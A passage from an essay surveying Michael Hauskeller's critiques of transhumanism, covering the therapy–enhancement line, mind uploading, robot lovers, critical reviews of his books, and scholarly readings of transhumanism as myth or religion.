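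Hauskeller also claims that the public has come to accept the identity thesis, but his evidence is poor. He cites a blogger who believes that Michael Jackson is an immortal alien, and a Google search for "enhancement and therapy" whose results included "motivational enhancement therapies" and "cognitive enhancement therapies". The first is counselling for people with drinking or drug problems and the second is a treatment for people with schizophrenia, so both are therapy in the ordinary sense.

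### Whether the line matters

Hauskeller shows why people might care where the line between therapy and enhancement falls. If enhancement is therapy, we are entitled to it as we are to treatment when we are ill. But he doesn't show that the entitlement depends on the line. A healthy child who gets a measles vaccine acquires a new resistance, and most people think she has a right to it, whatever we call it. De Grey's repairs are also hard to classify. Each would only restore a body to an earlier state, which sounds like therapy, but a person who had enough of them would live longer than any human ever has.

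A practical reason to keep the line between therapy and enhancement comes from transhumanists. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, accept that when we try to enhance complex evolved systems we poorly understand, our interventions "often fail or backfire". They suggest that the common feeling that therapy is fine and enhancement suspect may reflect this. If so, the line is a rough guide to risk, and we could rely on it less as we learned more.

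Therapy also has a natural end, and this would matter even if every treatment were safe. A doctor can stop once a broken leg is set. On Harris's definition, treatment would never end, because each improvement would make new alternatives possible, and compared with those we would be disabled again. People who lived for a thousand years would be in a harmed condition as soon as two thousand became possible. If Harris accepts this and says that progress has no end, then "cure" is the wrong word for what he is offering, and he should defend endless improvement without claiming that it is as urgent as medicine.

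Some transhumanists also think that concern for all sentient beings obliges us to "uplift" animals by making them more intelligent and their lives more like ours. In his paper on the subject, Hauskeller replies that this would destroy the animal as an animal and deny it the freedom to live as the kind of creature it is. He sees the old myth of human superiority in the proposal. His objection doesn't count against vaccinating a dog, so he too needs some way to distinguish treating a creature from remaking it.

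Hauskeller also questions the argument that we must enhance people because the "genetic lottery" is unfair to some of them. Nobody decided who would get which talents, so he doubts that it makes sense to call the result unfair. The American philosopher John Rawls had already granted that the natural distribution of talents is neither just nor unjust, and held that justice concerns what institutions do about it. A supporter of enhancement can likewise say that being born with little talent is not an injustice to a child, but that a society might wrong her by refusing help it could easily give.

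### Mind uploading

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Engineers would scan the brain, build a software model of how its parts interact, and run the model. If the body is the defect, this would be the most thorough remedy, because the person would no longer need a body. Hauskeller (2012) argued in *My Brain, My Mind, and I* that the hope of surviving this way depends on several doubtful assumptions.

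These arguments come from the paper, and it is unclear whether *Mythologies of Transhumanism* repeats them. The book has a chapter called "Gods Rather than Cyborgs", and its publisher lists "the drive to upgrade from flesh to machine" among its themes, but neither the chapter title nor the listed theme mentions uploading. The paper's opening lines reappear almost word for word in an earlier book, *Better Humans?*, where Hauskeller returned to the subject in *Going cyber*.

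Hauskeller begins by doubting that a working copy of a brain would be conscious. It would be if functionalism, the theory that a mind depends on how the parts of a system interact and not on what they are made of, is true. The philosopher Ned Block objected that, if functionalism were true, the people of China could produce a mind by passing signals to one another in the right pattern. Hauskeller agrees that this sounds absurd, but he doesn't think it refutes functionalism, since nobody has tried it. He considers the question empirical, so we would have to build a copy and see.

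Nobody had emulated a whole human brain by December 2026, and doing so might not settle the matter. Conscious Entities' *Downloading Hauskeller*, a blogger's reply to the paper, raises the question of how we would test the copy for consciousness. An accurate copy would say it was conscious whether or not it was, because the original would say so.

Suppose that the copy is conscious. Hauskeller's next point is that it still might not be *you*. John Danaher, a philosopher who writes about law and technology, made the difficulty clear by setting out the functionalist argument in steps. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Can we upload our minds?* (2013), it runs:

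1. We can recreate a particular set of functional relationships in any medium.
2. A mind is simply a particular set of functional relationships.
3. So we can recreate a mind in a computer.
4. So we can preserve a person by uploading.

The last step doesn't follow from the one before. Two prints of the same photograph are exactly alike but are still two prints. If the scan left your brain unharmed, you would get up and go home, while a program in the laboratory would have a memory of lying down in the scanner. If the technicians then offered to kill you painlessly, on the grounds that you were safe in the computer, you would probably say no.

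A defender of uploading could reply that minds are more like novels than photographs. If you burn one copy of *Ulysses*, the novel survives in the others. Hauskeller answers that a novel needs a reader, and that two readers absorbed in the same page would remain two people even if nothing else were in their minds. Conscious Entities doubts that two readers ever have identical thoughts, but accepts that being the same person takes more than having the same thoughts. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff holds that there is only one self, present in every conscious mind. Hauskeller points out that if Zuboff is right, we don't need uploading, because each of us will live on in everybody else.

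The best argument that a person could survive uploading appeals to gradual change. Ray Kurzweil imagines a man, Jack, who gets a cochlear implant, then artificial help with vision and memory, and finally an electronic brain. The argument is that if he was still Jack after each earlier operation, he should still be Jack after the last. Hauskeller replies that many small changes can add up to a large one, just as water cooled degree by degree stays liquid until it freezes. He also notes that the last operation is different in kind, because it copies Jack's brain into a computer, whereas the earlier ones left most of him in place.

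This works against Kurzweil's version, but a defender can drop the copying and replace Jack's neurons one at a time. Danaher (2013), in the second part of *Can we upload our minds?*, gives the strongest reply, though a modest one. Most of the body's cells replace themselves without turning us into someone else. The water example shows only that gradual replacement *could* end a self. To be sure that it must, we would have to think some brain cells irreplaceable. Danaher admits that many neurons last a lifetime. He could add that even these constantly renew their molecules. So we evidently don't need to keep the same matter to survive, though we may still need living matter of the same kind.

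Danaher concludes that anyone who uploaded their mind would be gambling on a metaphysical theory. He wouldn't bet on surviving, but he would have nothing to lose if he were dying anyway. Hauskeller goes further and calls it "very likely" that the final step would end the self. His examples don't support that, since most show only what is conceivable.

His last group of arguments concerns the body. He denies that a mind is just information, because being aware of something is a way of processing information, not a further piece of it. He also denies that the brain alone produces the mind. Brain damage disturbs our thinking, but he argues that this doesn't prove the brain produces it, since painting a window black stops us seeing out even though the window doesn't produce our sight. Conscious Entities makes the good objection that if the brain were only a window, a man knocked unconscious should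 find on waking that his thoughts had carried on without it.

Hauskeller is more convincing when he says that we know and love people as whole bodies, including how they hold a knife or sip tea, and that a mere program would be at best a "stripped-down, rudimentary self". But an uploaded mind could control a robot body, as Philosophical Disquisitions mentions, and the robot might sip tea in the same way. Hauskeller has given a reason not to want a life without a body, but uploading might offer other kinds of life.

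### Automatic sweethearts

The title of the book's last chapter, "Automatic Sweethearts", echoes the American philosopher William James, who imagined a soulless girl who behaved exactly like a loving one. James thought no one would accept her as a full substitute, because we want the feeling behind affectionate behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

In a related 2017 chapter, Hauskeller defines a person as a being that is self-aware and self-concerned. There is something it is like to be such a being, and it cares what happens, especially to itself. A pseudo-person behaves in the same way but has neither quality. Hauskeller argues that even if engineers could build pseudo-persons that did everything a human lover does, and did it just as well, love and sex with them would never be as satisfying as with a real person.

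Hauskeller's claim is doubtful as a prediction about how people would feel. A man whose wife only pretends to love him may be content until he finds out. But he wanted her to love him, so he lacks what he wanted even while content. The claim is much more convincing if "satisfying" means getting what we want from a lover, and not just feeling as if we had it.

Artificial companions already exist. Naked Capitalism's *People Are Marrying Holograms and Making Friends with Chatbots* (2026) cites a study in which 75 per cent of chatbot users believed the chatbots were conscious. This finding is consistent with Hauskeller's argument, because those users don't think they have settled for a pseudo-person. If they are mistaken, they are in the same position as the contented husband.

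A robot that really was a person would avoid this problem, but it would have moral status, so its owner would own someone. Hauskeller also thinks it is more satisfying to be loved by a person who freely chooses you than by one whose makers programmed her to love you. A human lover can change her mind, and nobody designed her tastes to benefit a particular customer, even though genes and upbringing shaped them and she didn't choose whom to fall in love with either. If the robot could change her mind too, she would be about as free as we are, but her buyer would have no guarantee that she would stay.

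Hauskeller also thinks the wish for robot lovers reflects a transhumanist desire for complete autonomy, which is only possible for someone who cuts all ties with other persons and lives in a world where nobody else is real. This may well describe some buyers of robot lovers, but it doesn't fit transhumanists in general. They mostly want control over their own bodies and minds, and they can want that without wanting to be alone. Bostrom's 170-year-old posthuman, for example, still spends time helping people in trouble.

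## Reviews, rival readings and later debate, 2013 to 2026

Hauskeller's critics began with *Better Humans?*, the first of his three books on enhancement. He argues there that we can only make people better *at* something, not better as such, and that a gain in one respect may bring a loss in another. A more compassionate person might be less cheerful, for example, because she would notice more suffering. The philosopher Jonny Anomaly, reviewing the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* in 2013, accepted that such trade-offs exist but thought them ordinary. He argued that we have to weigh risks against benefits in all medicine, and that thoughtful supporters of enhancement already do so. He also complained that the book's arguments were "almost entirely negative".

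### Evolution and the puppet strings

Anomaly's most interesting objection concerns moral enhancement. Hauskeller had written that people engineered by others to be good would be "mere puppets hanging from strings". Anomaly replies that we are already in that condition, since evolution has "engineered" us to have certain moral dispositions. He finds it strange to think that changing them deliberately would make us less free. A drug that calmed a hot-tempered man who wants to be patient might even make him somewhat freer, because he could at last act as he wishes.

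Hauskeller could answer from the same passage, where he objects that other people "would have decided for us what is evil and what is not". Our dispositions always have some cause, but evolution doesn't decide anything. Anomaly insists on this himself later in the review, when he criticises the American philosopher Michael Sandel for asking us to accept life as a gift. Anomaly says nature can't give gifts because natural selection is a pointless process without intentions, which would also mean that it can't pull strings.

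Given this answer, Hauskeller would have to explain why engineering is worse than upbringing, since parents and teachers also decide for children what is evil. He might say that a child can argue with a lesson and reject it when she is older, whereas someone with engineered dispositions would have to use those dispositions to judge the people who chose them. But upbringing also shapes the judgement with which we later assess it, so the difference is one of degree. The objection is a good one against a government that treats its citizens without asking them, but it has no force against the hot-tempered man who chooses the drug for himself.

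Hauskeller's other argument about moral enhancement closes part of that gap, and the two arguments are stronger together than either is alone. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Researchers found that after a spray of oxytocin people offered more and accepted less. If only some people take the treatment, someone who hasn't can keep £8 out of £10 and rely on a treated partner to accept the other £2. Anomaly grants that cooperation could break down in this way. So voluntary treatment might let selfish people exploit generous ones, while compulsory treatment would bring back the worry about other people deciding for us.

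Hauskeller's argument from Kant against life extension is weaker. Kant held that we should act only on principles that everyone could follow. Hauskeller says that, with scarce resources and a growing population, we could not all follow the principle "if we can abolish death, we will do so". Anomaly points out that we could all follow a principle of extending our lives *provided that resources are sufficiently abundant*. Anomaly is right, and the dispute is then about how much food and space there will be.

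Anomaly takes boredom more seriously. Hauskeller doubts that we could go on "looking upon the world with fresh eyes" for ever, and Anomaly calls this a deep problem. Anomaly thinks it is an open question whether we could engineer ourselves to keep delighting in things. Still, many of us would like the chance to try, and Hauskeller concedes that a bored immortal could always end his life.

Andy Miah, who said in the *Superhuman* exhibition that not much had changed since Greek athletes oiled their skin, also reviewed the book. In *Better Humans?*, a review for *Times Higher Education*, Miah (2013) found Hauskeller's rejection of enhancement "compelling" but said that Hauskeller had failed to notice that enhancement had already begun. Miah's examples were laser eye surgery that leaves people with better than perfect sight, coffee, and fluoride in tap water. This argument, which the exhibition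 also made, refutes anyone who rejects all enhancement, but accepting coffee or spectacles does not commit us to living for a thousand years.

Miah also complained that Hauskeller had ignored writers outside analytic philosophy and bioethics, such as Donna Haraway. Haraway belongs to a school called posthumanism, which, despite its name, mostly opposes transhumanism. Posthumanists want to break down the boundaries we draw between humans, animals and machines, and they distrust the ideal of the rational, self-perfecting individual. Hauskeller's 2016 book does discuss posthumanists.

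### Whether wanting more makes us value less

John Danaher, who later in 2013 wrote about uploading, examined an earlier article by Hauskeller in a series that appeared on the website of IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that Bostrom and Hughes had founded. He set out the argument behind Hauskeller's complaint about Mozart and Muzak like this:

1. It is good to appreciate that our lives have a value of their own, which doesn't depend on comparison.
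2. The drive for enhancement leads us to think that a thing is good only because it is better than something else.
3. So the drive for enhancement is bad.

Danaher noticed that the first premise clashes with a common account of why death is bad, which is that it deprives us of good things we would otherwise have had. That account judges a life by comparing it with a longer one. The clash needn't be a problem for Hauskeller, because in *Better Humans?* he sides with the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who held that death is neither good nor bad for the dead. But Epicurus's view is hard to accept. Most people think that a woman who dies at twenty has lost something, and it is difficult to say what she has lost without mentioning the years she might have had.

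Danaher objected to the second premise, suggesting that posthumans might exchange one set of valuable things for another, and that this could be worth doing if the new set were better. Agar had already questioned whether such things would be valuable *for us*. Dogs have a far better sense of smell than we do, but we don't feel obliged to adopt their values, so it's unclear why we should adopt a posthuman's. The transhumanist reply in IEET's *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* concedes that something isn't valuable just because some possible posthuman would value it, since posthumans could be mistaken too. But it maintains that there may be values for us that we can realise only by becoming posthuman, and may not fully understand until then. This position is coherent, but it means nobody could check beforehand whether the exchange was good.

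Danaher accepted that Hauskeller was mainly worried about an attitude, since someone who always wants the next improvement may never be satisfied with the last. The philosopher Frances Kamm had objected, in reply to Sandel, that people can seek enhancement without craving mastery. Hauskeller answered that people can fall victim to the craving even if it didn't motivate them at the start. Danaher wasn't sure about this, and the answer makes Hauskeller's claim hard to test, because no honest report of a modest motive could count against it. In a later paper, *Hyperagency and the Good Life*, Danaher considered the worry that life would lose its meaning if we could control all our own beliefs, desires and moods. He concluded that Hauskeller's version and three others either fail or give only weak reasons to avoid enhancement.

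Bostrom took up a similar worry at length in *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World* (2024). He supposes that the technology works and that people use it well, and asks what would be worth doing if machines could do every job better and people could alter their own minds at will. He takes seriously the possibility that utopia would be empty. But he assumes that all has gone well, so the book can't reassure anyone who doubts that it will.

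### Readers of the 2016 book

*Mythologies of Transhumanism* seems to have attracted few reviews. In *Leaving well enough alone*, the philosopher Drew Chastain (2018) reviewed it in the journal *Ethical Perspectives* together with *Better Humans?* and *Sex and the Posthuman Condition*. Hauskeller published a four-page reply in the same issue, *Radical human enhancement and the quest for a meaningful life* (2018). Chastain later wrote chapters on meaning and on sacredness with Hauskeller for a 2022 collection, according to Loyola University New Orleans' *Drew Chastain* page. Lantz Fleming Miller (2016) reviewed *Sex and the Posthuman Condition* on its own. He praised how Hauskeller wove works of world literature into the argument but thought that some of the argument needed more explanation.

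The literary scholars Klonowska, Kolbuszewska and Maziarczyk (2018) quote the 2016 book with approval in *Brave New Human in (Trans/Post)Humanist Utopias*, their introduction to a set of essays on utopian fiction. Their quotations show that Hauskeller kept the comparisons with Cockaigne, the Golden Age and alchemy from his 2012 essay. He also extended the charge of utopianism to the posthumanists, whose hope of dissolving every boundary he calls "clearly itself a utopian idea". This is fairer than charging only one side, but it makes the charge less damaging, because a label that fits both transhumanists and their fiercest academic critics doesn't help us decide which of them is right.

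Klonowska and her colleagues also reject More's contrast between utopia and perpetual progress. They cite Lyman Tower Sargent, a historian of utopian writing, who says that perfection was never a characteristic of utopian fiction. More's contrast therefore relies on defining utopia as perfect, a definition that specialists have given up.

They also describe a way of thinking about posthumans that isn't utopian. The philosopher David Roden defines posthumans as descendants of present humans, in a wide sense that includes machines, who have ceased to be human because of some technological change. He doesn't claim that they would be better than we are. Without that claim, his definition makes no promise to be suspicious of, but it also gives no reason to want to become posthuman, so a transhumanist can't rely on it alone.

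### Rhetoric, faith and religion

Other scholars have read transhumanism as a story, and some as a faith. James Herrick, a professor of rhetoric at Hope College, comes closest to Hauskeller. Josh Panos reviews Herrick's book *Visions of Technological Transcendence* in Black Gate's *Enhancement, Singularity, and the Power of Myth* and quotes its thesis that transhumanist rhetoric is "a skillfully constructed prophetic mythology". Herrick holds that myths give order to experience, bind groups together and ultimately determine what people find rational. The last claim closely resembles Hauskeller's view that logos stays rooted in mythos.

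A myth that someone has skilfully constructed is different from one that we have inherited without noticing. Hauskeller mostly asks which old wishes an argument appeals to, while Herrick studies how scientists and science-fiction writers built up a vision of the future. Herrick doesn't say whether that future will come, and he ends with questions, such as who should decide what counts as progress. His most useful observation, in Panos's account, is that futurist writers treat the speed of a change as evidence that the change is right. A reader can spot this mistake in reasoning without any theory of myth.

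Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, an intellectual historian at Arizona State University, makes a stronger claim in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012). She argues that transhumanism puts religious hopes into the language of science and credits technology with the power to save us. She points out that Julian Huxley published the treatise *Religion without Revelation* in 1927, thirty years before his essay on transhumanism. The earlier book may explain the wrong date in Hauskeller. Her best evidence is that Ray Kurzweil has speculated about using technology to resurrect his father. Writing as an Orthodox Christian, the nineteenth-century Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov had already called on humanity to raise the dead by scientific means.

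She is less convincing about transhumanism as a whole. She lists features it shares with traditional religions, including the pursuit of perfection, concern about poverty and sickness, and the belief that the future will be better than the past. Communism had all of these, and so do many political parties. She also says that the strand of transhumanism concerned with enhancing people now is "straightforwardly secular" and that only the strand concerned with immortality in computers is full of religious themes. Yet she concludes that transhumanism functions as a religion "by all measures", a description that, on her own account, fits Kurzweil far better than John Harris.

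Two Hungarian scholars, Horváth and Lovász (2026), press this point against her in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*. They note that she also classes transhumanism as a New Religious Movement, the scholarly term for what people often call cults. Such groups are typically small and claim secret knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with her approval of another scholar's phrase "technoreligion for the masses". They add that in a later essay she criticises transhumanists for ignoring that the truly transcendent is unknowable, a theologian's premise that an atheist has no reason to accept. They also report Boris Rähme's opposite view that most transhumanism lacks anything supernatural and is better described as an ideology.

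Horváth and Lovász propose to settle the matter by looking at what transhumanists experience. They use William James's four marks of mystical experience as their test: it is hard to put into words, seems to reveal some deep truth, doesn't last long, and makes the person feel in the grip of a greater power. Their main example is a member of the Mormon Transhumanist Association who needed urgent medical help during childbirth. She recalled listening to the hum of her "beloved machines" and feeling grateful to them because they had given life to her and her son.

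Her story is moving, but it proves little about transhumanism as a whole. She already belonged to a religious group, so the religious character of her experience is unsurprising. She also seems to have described it quite well. The paper cautiously concludes that transhumanism "can function as a religion" in so far as it produces such experiences. It calls for more research, which is needed because nobody has yet shown that the secular majority of transhumanists have them.

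James judged religious experiences by their effects on people's lives rather than by their origins. Anyone who applies that rule to transhumanism will care much less about Hauskeller's discussion of Cockaigne and much more about what transhumanists do.

James Hughes comes near to doing this. In a companion essay to Tirosh-Samuelson's, he traced the links between transhumanism and millennialism, the belief that a perfect age is coming. She reports that he also described religious transhumanism as a distinct strand of the movement. He remained a transhumanist, and had urged his fellow transhumanists, most of them atheists, to talk to religious believers, because making safe enhancement available to everyone would need a broad coalition. Hughes accepts much of the history that critics use against the movement, but draws a practical lesson from it. If his position is consistent, he and the critics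 must be divided by something other than that history.

The charge of utopian myth has since spread to writers outside the movement. Bentz (2025), in *Homo Deus as Utopian Myth*, applies it to the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. His keywords include Eric Voegelin, a political philosopher who thought that modern utopian politics was a new form of the ancient heresy of gnosticism. Harari is hard to criticize as a utopian because much of *Homo Deus* is a forecast, and a person can expect a change without wanting it. Horváth and Lovász, who don't discuss Bentz, object to explanations like Voegelin's because they think these lump together people who await a final transformation and people who only want gradual reform with no end point.

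### Hauskeller's later diagnosis

Hauskeller has moved from the stories to the feelings behind them. In *Ephemeroi* (2019), he asks what it is like to be a transhumanist and interprets the movement as a reaction to the experience of being weak, vulnerable and mortal. He argues that these same experiences are connected with what makes life valuable. In a more recent essay, *The delusion behind upgrading humanity or ending it*, he compares transhumanists with antinatalists, who think people should stop having children. He says both believe life as it is now isn't good enough to be truly worth living, though transhumanists want to redesign it while antinatalists want to let it die out.

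The comparison suits Pearce's plan to abolish suffering, but it suits supporters of life extension much less well. The very old patients in Bostrom's hospital example who refused to give up any time weren't in despair about life. Someone who hopes to live to a thousand may think human life is poor, or he may think it is very good and far too short.
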